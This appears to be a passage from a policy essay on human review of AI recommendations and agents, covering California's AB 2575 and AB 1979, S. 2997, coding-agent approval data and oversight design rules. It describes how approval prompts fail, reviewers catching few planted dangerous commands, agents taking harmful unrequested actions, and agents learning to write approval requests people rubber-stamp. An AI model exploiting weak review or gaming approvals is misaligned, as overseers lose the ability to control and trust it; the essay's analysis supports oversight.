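|---|---|---|
| Adherence target or score for agreement | Bars a bad review or lost raise if overrides contributed to it | Bars retaliation only if an override was the sole reason |
| Sign-off by a superior | Requires a timely way to override, so a slow sign-off might be unlawful | Unclear |
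| Written justification | Probably allowed if it is short | Probably allowed |
| Discipline | Barred if the override contributed to it | Barred if the override was the sole reason |
| Legal liability | Malpractice suits over overrides remain possible | Malpractice suits remain possible, but a company can't use a missed override as a complete defense |
| Productivity quota | Allowed | Allowed |

Both bills are limited to health care, so neither would have helped content moderators, Allegheny County's call screeners or the social worker in the invented benefits case.

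### Newsom's veto and AB 1979

The Assembly gave AB 2575 final approval by 51 votes to 16, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. According to Azra Bihorac in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill would have made the Labor Commissioner, who handles workers' complaints, decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. He did not discuss the clause on superseding causes in the message. Reversing the veto would take two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly.

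The legislature had tried to address this objection in advance. Under the final text, the Commissioner could consider evidence that a worker had provided poor care but did not have to decide whether the care was poor. Labor agencies often judge whether an employer's stated reason is genuine without settling the underlying dispute. If a hospital fired a nurse for missing one blood test but had never disciplined anyone else for the same lapse, the Commissioner could doubt the hospital's reason without knowing much about sepsis.

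The objection is stronger when the override itself is the alleged poor care. Suppose a nurse dismisses an alert, the patient gets worse and the hospital suspends her. The hospital says it suspended her for ignoring obvious symptoms, but she says it was for overriding the software. The Commissioner would probably need to know how obvious the symptoms were to decide who is right. The legislature could have let the office seek advice from the nursing board, which would have met the objection while keeping the protection. S. 2997 raises a similar problem for the Department of Labor, although the bill's test depends on the professional's own judgment at the time.

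On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise independent judgment when software informs a patient's care (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). It also bars AI from independently doing work that requires a license. An earlier version would have required these facilities to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on the software's output, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Hospital Association urged a no vote in May (Farouk, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, 2026) but became neutral after the bill was amended, according to its *Bill Tracker*.

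The new wording is vaguer than a ban on automated decisions, but it could protect reviewers more. A hospital might satisfy a ban by having somebody sign each decision. Under the new wording, a hospital that disciplines nurses whenever they disagree with the software would find it harder to argue that they can exercise independent judgment. However, AB 1979 puts the duty on the hospital and does not include AB 2575's protection from retaliation, so a nurse would have to persuade a regulator or a court that "reasonable steps" include not punishing her for an override.

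In a release carried by Targeted News Service, National Nurses United said that the veto gives hospitals permission to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI. That overstates its effect, since the veto left existing law unchanged. California already prohibits hospitals from retaliating against staff who report concerns about patient safety. This law may protect a nurse who complains about a protocol, but it is less clear that it would protect one who departs from it without reporting a concern. The veto was also an exception. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had sought, including limits on using AI to fire people.

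### Whether the bills would protect bad overrides

David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that under AB 2575, a clinician who harmed a patient by overriding the software would be "insulated from remedial actions". Ortega replied that nurses must still follow the standard of care. The final text supports her, because an employer could still act on a failure to meet that standard.

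Simon's objection applies better to S. 2997. A hospital that noticed a nurse repeatedly dismissing correct alerts could retrain her, but giving her a bad review might be illegal if her overrides contributed to it. She would only have to show that she had thought each override was appropriate, and careless or overconfident people usually think that about their decisions. The bill lets patients sue for malpractice, but only after they have been harmed. Angelova and her colleagues' findings on bail judges are a reason to take the objection seriously.

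The bills also differ in how they treat a worker who accepts a wrong recommendation. AB 2575 would have protected her reliance on the software, while S. 2997 protects only overrides. In the model of the reviewer's choice, suppose that her employer is responsible for half of a (what she loses by accepting a wrong recommendation), half of k (what she loses by overriding a right one) and all of c (what she loses by any override), and that each bill would remove every penalty it covers.

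| Law | a | k | c | How sure she must be to override | Most effort she will spend on a check if 10% of recommendations are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.05 |
| Overrides protected | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 33% | 0.10 |
| Overrides and reliance protected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.05 |

If the law protects only overrides, she will override a recommendation she thinks is probably right. That may be sensible for a nursing home discharge but dangerous for a sepsis alert. If the law also protects relying on the recommendation, she will go back to acting on her best guess, but she will have no more reason to check the recommendation than she had before the law. The real AB 2575 was weaker than the bottom row suggests, because an employer could still have punished poor care whether she had overridden the recommendation or followed it.

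Supporters can fairly answer that doing nothing also protects bad decisions made by software. Ortega argued that employers press workers to defer to systems that may be wrong or biased. The committee's analysis cites a tool from Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the tool rated them as lower-risk than equally sick white patients. An override could correct such a score, and S. 2997 expressly protects overrides needed to comply with civil rights law. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, said nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients.

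### Whether hiding override data would hide bias

Reviewers can be biased too, and S. 2997's ban on sharing override data could make their bias harder to find. Suppose 20 doctors each receive 200 alerts about Black patients and 200 about white patients. Nineteen of them dismiss half of the alerts for each group, while one dismisses 60% of those about Black patients and 40% of those about white patients. That doctor's gap of 20 percentage points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For all 20 doctors combined, the gap is only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

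An analyst who already had the full log might spot the difference, but telling the doctor's supervisor would probably count as "sharing", which the bill does not define. The bill's exceptions do not mention a hospital's own quality review or even feedback to the doctor. The exception for legal proceedings helps only after somebody suspects a problem, and a patient whose doctor dismissed one alert cannot know how that doctor handled the other 399.

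Still, the ban addresses a real danger, because an employer needs individual override rates to enforce an adherence target and can easily attribute a bad review based on them to something else. AB 2575 contained no such ban, so a California hospital could have kept ranking its nurses by how often they disagreed with the software.

Congress could narrow the ban by letting a confidential peer review committee, but not the managers who decide pay and promotion, see data that identifies individual doctors. Hospitals already use such committees to examine doctors' mistakes. The committee could check whether the overrides were right and coach a doctor whose overrides were often wrong. But if coaching failed and patients were at risk, the committee would have to tell someone with the power to remove the doctor from duty.

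## People who supervise AI agents under the same pressures

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or a web browser, while a person supervises it. Most of the evidence about these supervisors comes from software development, where coding agents write and test programs. Some employers now count AI use in performance reviews, but there is much less evidence that they penalize people for rejecting an agent's work. Supervisors still approve a lot of agents' work, probably because agents send them more decisions than they can make carefully.

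### How it differs from checking one recommendation

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent searches the code, installs a testing tool, runs a script, edits four files and runs the tests. Before many of these steps, it may stop and ask her for permission through an approval prompt. At the end, it submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect when someone merges it into the project's code.

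The developer therefore has to check the agent's actions as well as its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an action's effects may never appear in the code. If the script deleted some customer records, she could read all four edited files without finding out. Researchers know little about whether people who review code carefully are equally careful with prompts.

A naviHealth coordinator gets one estimate per patient, but according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a developer supervising an AI agent may get hundreds of approval prompts in a session. Reviewing 200 prompts at 20 seconds each would take more than an hour. The prompts also tend to show a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of problems involving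 agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge.

An agent's actions also build on one another. If the agent misdiagnoses the double charge at step 3, the next 37 steps may all be sensible ways of fixing the wrong problem. A developer who notices at step 40 has to throw most of that work away. She loses the work only if she objects, so the loss acts as an override penalty even though no employer set it, and it grows with every step she approves.

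A supervisor can interrupt the agent at any time. When the agent asks for permission, it waits for her to respond. If she has turned the prompts off, it continues unless she interrupts it, so she can stop a mistake only if she is watching.

### How often people approve, reject and interrupt

The most detailed figures come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent sometimes presents for approval. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

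Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% alone can't prove this, because most of the commands were probably harmless. The contrast with plans is more informative. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and rejecting it early wastes little work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of edits give people the most information, while the command-by-command prompts that dominate commercial products give the least. But people may reject a plan just to add a detail, so the 39% doesn't measure how many plans were bad.

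Experienced users of AI agents approve fewer steps but interrupt more often. The Decoder reports Anthropic data in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that people change strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. The interruption rate also reflects only the problems that users noticed.

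Agents are harder to supervise when several run at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. He goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic also ran a seeded test, for which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

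Nobody penalized the testers for saying no, so the result points to habit or automation bias rather than suppressed disagreement. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment for the dangerous prompt. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the decline would partly reflect which testers got that far rather than fatigue. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, so a developer working on her own project might be more careful.

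The experiment was used to argue for a product, auto mode, in which an automated check replaces the prompts and blocks actions it classifies as risky. The check caught 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their judgment would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. But the announcement gives no figure for safe commands that the check blocks.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes.

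In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Supervisors who keep that setting will see far fewer approval prompts, so they will oversee the agent mainly by interrupting it or reviewing its finished work. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

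### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly "direct and review" the work instead of writing it line by line. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution or say how much of the code goes into use without human changes.

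Even so, the figures suggest how much there is to review. If an engineer spent 10% of her time in 2024 reading colleagues' code, and the amount she had to review grew 45-fold, reading it at the same speed would now take four and a half times her working week. People at such a company must be reading much faster, or leaving much of the code to automated review. According to the filing, Claude also helps review code.

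Other developers describe a milder version of this. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 78% had more pull requests to review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. The survey also asked respondents how willing they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests.

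| Type of change | Likely to accept if a person wrote it | Likely to accept if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behavior | 79% | 62% |
| Reorganizing code without changing its behavior | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

These reviewers don't sound afraid to say no. The gaps probably exaggerate the effect of AI authorship, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about additional human explanation. People may also be stricter when answering a survey than when reviewing work at the end of a long day. One respondent had begun to examine new tests especially closely, because AI can produce many that look thorough but miss important cases.

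Records of actual reviews are harder to interpret. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. GitHub had no record of any review for 61% of them, but the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it. When the researchers compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects, the difference in how often people took part almost disappeared.

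| Review on record | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 35% |
| By AI only | 41% | 35% |
| By AI and people | 24% | 14% |
| By people only | 6% | 17% |

People helped review about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by humans. On the agents' pull requests, though, they usually worked alongside an AI reviewer, and 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human work. The remaining comments range from careful criticism to remarks such as "thanks", so they don't show how closely anyone read the code.

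Other evidence is mixed on whether reviewers rush. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, although the work of four of the five agents drew more comments. The merges may have been faster simply because agents got smaller, better-defined tasks. Across 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-written code, which could reflect greater care or worse code.

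*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that the effort is futile. In its account, people approve an agent's code because it looks right and passes the tests, and because real scrutiny takes too much work. It proposes that an independent agent do the review and that people step in only when that agent is uncertain or a change is especially risky. Anthropic's test supports part of this argument, but approving a single command is quite different from reading a finished change. Review also spreads knowledge of the code within a team. In the study of 300 projects, more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about improving code or finding defects, while people also discussed how the code worked and shared what they knew.

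### Targets for using AI

Many employers now measure how much their staff use AI. Meta formally grades its employees on it, according to eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026). Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use because employees were inflating their numbers, but it kept AI metrics in its revised guideline for software engineers, according to Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, told Fortune (2026) that the company had backtracked on counting AI use in evaluations because AI did not fit some jobs.

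*Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the software company Adaptavist. Of those surveyed, 52% said they used AI more than necessary to meet their employer's expectations, 47% said they were judged on how much they used it rather than on the quality of their work, and 37% worried they could lose their job if they didn't use it. These are workers' own reports in a company's survey, so they are better evidence of the pressure developers feel than of what employers do.

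Employers have a reasonable case for some pressure to use AI tools. DORA, a research program on software teams, says that tracking use can get hesitant developers to experiment, and that a team can't benefit from a tool nobody has tried. But a usage target can also produce a lot of pointless activity. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. More employees tried the assistant, but 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company cut the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, and these useless queries made up about 90% of the drop. Monthly sales rose by 7% among sales staff.

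Pressure to use AI is different from a penalty for overriding it, and the two can conflict. Companies often measure use in tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about using extra tokens to avoid being seen as using too few. That worry gives a developer no reason to accept bad work from an agent, because rejecting it and asking for another attempt uses more tokens.

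A target for the share of code that AI writes is closer to an adherence target. One internet company in Shenzhen requires its programmers to generate more than 80% of their code with AI, and those who fall short get lower quarterly ratings, according to Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026). Suppose a programmer there produces 10,000 lines in a month, 85% of them with AI. If she rejects a 600-line change from the agent and writes it herself, her share falls to 79% and she misses the target. Sending it back to the agent for correction would keep her share at 85%. The target therefore penalizes overriding the agent by writing the code by hand, which may be the quickest fix when the agent keeps making the same mistake.

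These reports document pressure to use AI, but they don't establish that any employer has penalized a worker for rejecting an agent's work. Such cases may exist, and a rating based on AI-written code could easily hide one. Huxiu also describes an employee who deliberately left the AI's mistakes uncorrected for fear of being dismissed once it had learned the job, a worry that can arise without any target for AI use.

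### Where the earlier cases carry over

Of these pressures, time pressure applies most directly to people who supervise AI agents. A developer with a growing queue of pull requests is in much the same position as a Cigna doctor with a four-minute handle time, even if the developer's employer sets no review quota.

People who supervise AI agents often face very different consequences for accepting bad work. An insurer's reviewer rarely hears what happened to a patient after a wrongful denial, but an engineer who merges a faulty change may have to repair it herself the same night. Suppose a bad merge harms her three times as much as a mistaken rejection, and every rejection also carries a penalty that harms her half as much as a mistaken rejection. By the threshold formula, she should still reject the agent's work once she thinks there is a 37.5% chance that it is wrong. This may help explain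 why the developers in the survey were so willing to demand more of AI-written code.

That protection depends on who has to maintain the code. In the same survey, 42% of respondents wanted evidence, before they began reviewing an AI-written change, that a known person would maintain it. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a contributor submits generated code without explaining or testing it. An engineer who is about to change teams may worry less about a fault that takes a year to appear. A person who approves an agent's command may lose nothing if it deletes another department's data.

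Unlike claims reviewers, developers can also check an agent's work by running the program. They can usually undo a bad change, whereas nobody can undo a patient's fall at home after an early discharge. But passing tests are weaker evidence if the agent also wrote the tests, and some commands are irreversible.

Many developers also choose how closely to supervise by turning the prompts off or back on, while naviHealth's coordinators could not set their own target. A 97% approval rate among developers with that choice is therefore weaker evidence of suppressed disagreement than the same rate in an office that disciplines staff for overrides.

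The earlier examples would apply more fully if agents handled entire insurance or public benefits cases. A reviewer might then have to follow dozens of steps in each case while meeting an adherence target, with little chance of hearing about a wrong denial. The Decoder described Anthropic data showing that agents were widely used in software development but still rare in other fields, so there is little evidence yet about how supervisors behave under these conditions.

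## Design requirements for human oversight of AI agents

Companies now deciding how people will supervise their AI agents can avoid many of the pressures that have weakened human review elsewhere. Eight requirements follow from the cases and experiments. Some address pressures whose effects researchers have measured, although mostly in other kinds of work. The rest are inferences from a few cases or from the model of the reviewer's choice, and nobody has tested them on people who supervise agents.

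| Requirement | Finding behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| No performance measure counts agreement with the agent | After Community Notes began to score agreement, raters in the minority moved toward the majority | Evidence, from volunteers |
| Rejecting or stopping takes no more effort or permission than approving | In the annotation experiment, people corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work | Evidence |
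| The time a proper check takes sets the pace, and the agent slows to match | Patent examiners with fewer hours per application granted more patents and weaker ones | Evidence that time matters; inference that the agent should slow down |
| Employers assess reviewers on a sample of both approvals and rejections | A bonus aimed at cases where people tend to beat the AI raised accuracy, while a bonus for all independent work did not | Partly evidence |
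| Override records go to the people who correct the agent and not to line managers | Allegheny's screeners worked around faulty scores for more than two years, and the fault remained | Inference |
| Whoever sets output targets does not manage the reviewers | Robodebt staff had targets for the number of debt notices, and many processed notices without a proper check | Inference |
| Reviewers and the people affected have a protected route for complaints and appeals | naviHealth staff objected to denials in internal messages, but a senior manager said the company was unaware of the complaints | Inference |
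| Those who deployed the agent share responsibility for the errors that reviewers accept | After a false facial recognition match led to an arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed the investigators | Inference |

### Rejecting and stopping

Effort is the easiest pressure to remove, because it usually comes from the design of the software. In the simulation of psychologists, a single extra click discouraged overrides. Approving and rejecting an agent's action should therefore take the same number of clicks, and a reviewer should be able to stop a running agent without asking anyone. A company that wants written reasons can ask for them in a random tenth of all decisions, including approvals.

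An auditor can check whether rejecting an agent's work is as easy as approving it by counting the clicks and timing each. The auditor should also hold drills in which a reviewer stops an agent during a harmless task, because an untested stop button may not work. If the company doesn't require a form for every rejection, it will get fewer written reasons, and reviewers will sometimes stop work that was fine.

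Interrupting an agent can also do damage. If an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, stopping it there may be worse than letting it finish. Engineers can reduce this problem by having the agent work in stages that it can undo, and by requiring approval before any stage that is unsafe to interrupt. With shorter stages, a reviewer who notices a mistake late also has less work to throw away.

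Mistakenly rejecting an agent's action can do far more harm than mistakenly approving it, as when the agent proposes to disconnect a server that appears to have been hacked. The same can be true of a sepsis alert. The company could immediately send each such rejection to a second person, who would check the server directly. The first reviewer would not have to write a justification or wait for permission.

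### Time for each review

Suppose a team of agents takes 600 actions a day, one action in ten needs human review, and a proper review takes six minutes. The 60 reviews take six hours, about as much as one reviewer can do in an eight-hour shift with breaks and meetings.

Then the company triples the number of agents but hires no more reviewers. The 180 daily reviews now require 18 hours of work, but the reviewer still has only six, which leaves two minutes per review. If she still takes six minutes for each, the queue grows by 120 actions a day. After a five-day week, 600 actions are on hold, and she would need ten days to review them.

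The reviewer will probably start to approve some actions unread. Suppose that 10% of the actions that need review are wrong, and that a six-minute review catches 80% of those. Before the expansion, she reviewed all 60 actions a day, of which six were wrong, and approved 1.2 of the wrong ones on average. Now there are 180 actions a day, and 18 are wrong. If she reviews 60 at random and approves the other 120 unread, she still catches 4.8 mistakes on average but approves 13.2, which is eleven times as many as before, although the number of actions has only tripled.

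The company has several ways to avoid this.

| Choice | Actions per day | Reviewers | Prompts reviewed | Mistakes approved per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion | 600 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 1.2 |
| Expand and change nothing else | 1,800 | 1 | 60 of 180, at random | 13.2 |
| Hire two more reviewers | 1,800 | 3 | 180 of 180 | 3.6 |
| Review only the riskiest third | 1,800 | 1 | 60 of 180, by risk | 7.9 |
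| Slow the agents to their old pace | 600 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 1.2 |

The figure for ranking assumes that the riskiest third of the actions contains 70% of the mistakes. If the ranking were no better than chance, the reviewer would again approve 13.2 mistakes. The company can test the ranking by using six of the 60 daily reviews on random actions from the lower-risk two-thirds. Over a month of 20 working days, those 120 checks should include about five wrong actions if the ranking is as good as assumed, and about 12 if it is no better than chance.

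The best choice depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose each extra reviewer costs $400 a day and each extra action is worth $2. Ranking is then best if an approved mistake costs less than about $185, hiring is best between $185 and about $667, and slowing the agents is best above that. These prices are invented, but the order is likely to be similar elsewhere, because slowing the agents makes more sense as mistakes become more expensive.

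As a rule, the number of actions per day should not exceed

R × H / (s × t)

where R is the number of reviewers, H the review time each has per day, s the share of actions that need review and t the time a proper review takes. With one reviewer, 360 minutes, a share of 0.1 and six minutes per review, the limit is 600. The software can enforce it by giving the agents no new tasks while the queue is longer than a day's work.

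The company should measure the time a review needs by giving experienced reviewers a set of actions with known answers and recording how long they take to catch an acceptable share of the bad ones. It shouldn't use its staff's current average time, which will be too short if they are rushed. An auditor can compare the hours that reviews require each week with the hours scheduled, and check whether approvals get faster toward the end of a shift.

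Under the rule, a company must pay for more review time or leave some agents idle, and managers may object that competitors won't slow down. But the company can still hire reviewers or rank actions by risk. The rule only stops managers from increasing output by cutting review time without saying so. If they think the extra output is worth 12 more approved mistakes a day, they can make that decision openly and take responsibility for it.

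A catch rate of 80% may also be far too high. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of mistakes, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, three reviewers with six minutes per action would still approve about 15.6 of the 18 mistakes, and most of their wages would be wasted. A company should measure the catch rate with test cases that contain planted mistakes before it hires anyone.

### What the employer measures

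In the staffing example, six of the 60 actions are wrong on an average day. If the reviewer has to approve 95% of actions, she can reject only three. She will miss her target on most days if she catches more than half of the mistakes.

A company should keep reviewers' approval rates out of ratings, bonuses and rankings. It should also leave out close substitutes, such as the share of code that AI writes or the number of tasks an agent finishes without interruption. It should not set a minimum number of rejections either.

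An auditor can check whether a company penalizes overrides by comparing the ratings of reviewers whose decisions were equally accurate but who rejected different numbers of actions. If those who rejected more have lower ratings, the company is still penalizing overrides. Reading the bonus formula is not enough, because a manager may still hold rejections against people informally.

An unusual rejection rate is a good reason to re-review a reviewer's decisions, but her rating should depend on the result of that re-review. Managers could reasonably object to ignoring the rate altogether, because it is an easy way to spot possible mistakes. If an agent is right 99% of the time and a reviewer rejects a fifth of its actions, at least 19 of every 20 rejections are mistaken, unless she handles unusually hard cases.

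To rate the reviewer, the employer needs someone else to review a sample of her decisions blind. At 60 decisions a day, she makes 1,200 a month. Suppose 1,100 are approvals and 100 are rejections. A random sample of 60 would contain only about five rejections, too few to judge them. Drawing 40 approvals and 20 rejections separately would be better.

Suppose two of the 40 approvals and four of the 20 rejections turn out to be wrong.

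| Decision | Number in the month | Wrong in the sample | Estimated number wrong | Harm, if a wrong approval is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 1,100 | 5% | 55 | 165 |
| Rejections | 100 | 20% | 20 | 20 |

Her approvals do about eight times as much harm as her rejections, so she probably needs to look harder for mistakes, though a manager who saw only the 5% and the 20% might tell her to reject less. The estimate is rough because the sample of 40 contained only two mistakes, and the true number of wrong approvals could be from about 7 to 186. A manager can use one month's sample to help her improve, and samples from a whole team to check whether its reviews are working, but it would be unfair to dismiss someone over an estimate this rough.

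The re-review takes six hours a month for each reviewer, or 5% of her reviewing time. The company can check the process by having an outsider draw the sample and confirm that the second reviewer couldn't see the first decision.

Re-reviewing an agent's action is often harder than re-reviewing an insurance claim, because the situation is more likely to have changed since the first review. A command to delete a folder may be harmless when the first reviewer sees it but look destructive to a second reviewer days later, because somebody has since put the only copy of a file there. The system therefore has to save what the first reviewer saw, along with the state of the relevant files. The storage costs money, and the copies may contain private data that the company has to protect. If another AI model does the re-review, it may miss the same problems as the agent, so people should judge at least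 part of the sample.

### Who sees the override records

A rejected action is also useful information about the agent. If an agent makes the same mistake twice a day, its reviewer spends about 50 hours a year catching it. The engineers who maintain the agent should be told about every rejection, along with any reasons the reviewer gave, so that they can fix the cause.

Organizations should be careful about training an agent on records of reviewers' decisions. If they reward the agent whenever a person approves its action, it may learn to write approval requests that people accept instead of choosing better actions. They can reduce this risk by training only on decisions that a blind re-review has confirmed.

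Line managers should see group totals, not individual records. In a very small team, even the totals would reveal who rejected what, so the company could combine several teams or several months. An auditor can check who has opened the records and how many rejections led to a change in the agent. Staff will stop explaining their decisions if they report hundreds of mistakes and the engineers never change anything.

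Withholding reviewers' names could hide careless or biased reviewers, as could the ban on sharing override data in S. 2997. A small quality team with no say over pay or promotion should therefore see the names. If a re-review confirms that a reviewer's decisions are often wrong, the team should tell the reviewer's manager, without reporting how often the reviewer disagreed with the agent. This costs more than a dashboard open to everyone, and in a small company the quality team may be one person.

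### Who the reviewers answer to

A manager with a target for completed tasks has reason to prefer approvals, regardless of the criteria on the rating form. Reviewers are likely to notice this preference if the same manager decides their pay and holidays. They should instead report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the agents' output, such as the head of security or quality. To check this, an auditor needs the bonus terms as well as the organization chart, because two managers with different titles may share the same target.

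A separate review department can become too cautious. If its head gets blamed for mistakes but never for delays, she will want her staff to reject anything doubtful. Assessing the department on wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals helps prevent this, and the manager responsible for output should be able to appeal a rejection to a third person. A separate department also needs an extra manager, and its reviewers will be somewhat less familiar with the work. A company of ten people can't separate the roles, but it could pay an outsider to re-review a sample of decisions every few months.

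Reviewers also need a way to report problems larger than a single action, such as an agent having too much access or two minutes per action being too little time for review. They should be able to raise these with someone outside their chain of command and get a written answer by a fixed date. Customers and others affected by an agent's action need a similar way to appeal to someone who can reverse it. Their appeals also provide information that no reviewer has. If an agent wrongly cancels an order, the customer may be the only person who knows about the mistake.

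An auditor can check whether the complaint route is safe by tracking people for a year after they complain and comparing their ratings, shifts and dismissals with those of similar colleagues. Investigations take time, and some complaints will be unfounded. The protection should cover the complaint, not the quality of the reviewer's work, so that a poor reviewer can't protect her job by complaining. The employer can use the sample of decisions to judge her work separately. Existing whistleblower laws help in some of these cases, though many protect reports of a violation more clearly than a disagreement about workload.

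Organizations should decide who is responsible for mistakes before the agent starts work. In the staffing example, an executive would sign a document that accepts six minutes per review, an expected catch rate of 80% and about 1.2 approved mistakes a day. The executive is responsible if the reviewers let through roughly that number, but a reviewer who lets through far more than colleagues with the same workload is responsible for the excess. An auditor can count how many of a year's incident reports led to changes in the agent or the staffing, and how many led only to a warning for the reviewer. Executives will have to spend time on these investigations, and they may approve fewer agents.

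A serious objection to sharing responsibility is that people who can share the blame may take less care. Albright used the same idea to explain why judges in Kentucky followed recommendations. In the model of the reviewer's choice, suppose that both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the reviewer and that rejections carry no other penalty.

| What the executive takes on | How sure the reviewer must be to reject | Most effort she will spend on a check if 10% of actions are wrong |
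|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.10 |
| Half the blame for wrong approvals | 67% | 0.05 |
| Half the blame for both kinds of mistake | 50% | 0.05 |

If the executive shares the blame only for wrong approvals, the reviewer becomes more reluctant to reject. Sharing the blame for wrong rejections too solves that problem, but she still has less reason to check carefully. The employer therefore has to reward careful checking in some other way, and it can use the sample of her decisions to do so. Sharing the blame also gives the executive, who controls the number of reviewers and the pace of the agents, a reason to give reviewers enough time. That is probably worth making reviewers somewhat less fearful, but nobody has measured the tradeoff.

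### Three current proposals

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft on September 14, 2026, proposes rules for the company's in-house MAI models. The rules partly cover rejecting and stopping. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, Microsoft intends the 37-page code to guide model development from 2027.

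*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the code's provisions on human control. A model must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. When it works on its own, it must have an agreed stopping condition and needs new authorization to continue past it. It should have only the system access it needs. It must fail a task that it could finish only by meaningfully violating the code. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft code also bars models from hiding their reasoning.

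These rules would give a reviewer a working way to stop the agent and a record she can check, but no reason to use either. A request for new authorization is another approval prompt, and a reviewer whose employer counts finished tasks has good reason to approve it without checking. She could also be blamed if a model fails a task to comply with the code and this lowers her team's output.

The draft ranks the code above the policies of operators, the organizations that deploy the models, and those policies above users' preferences. An employer is usually the operator, and an employee who supervises the agent is probably a user. If a model followed the code, the employer could not instruct it to ignore an employee who stopped it. But the employer could still give her a bad rating for stopping it, because the ranking governs only the model's behavior. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson,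 2026) similarly describes the draft as setting behavioral boundaries for the models.

The provision closest to the reviewer's position makes operators responsible for using the models appropriately, but it is too general to rule out a target for how often reviewers follow the model. The draft also leaves employers' legal duties unchanged, including those under the EU's AI Act. Microsoft could go further in its contracts, for example by forbidding operators to score staff on how rarely they stop a model.

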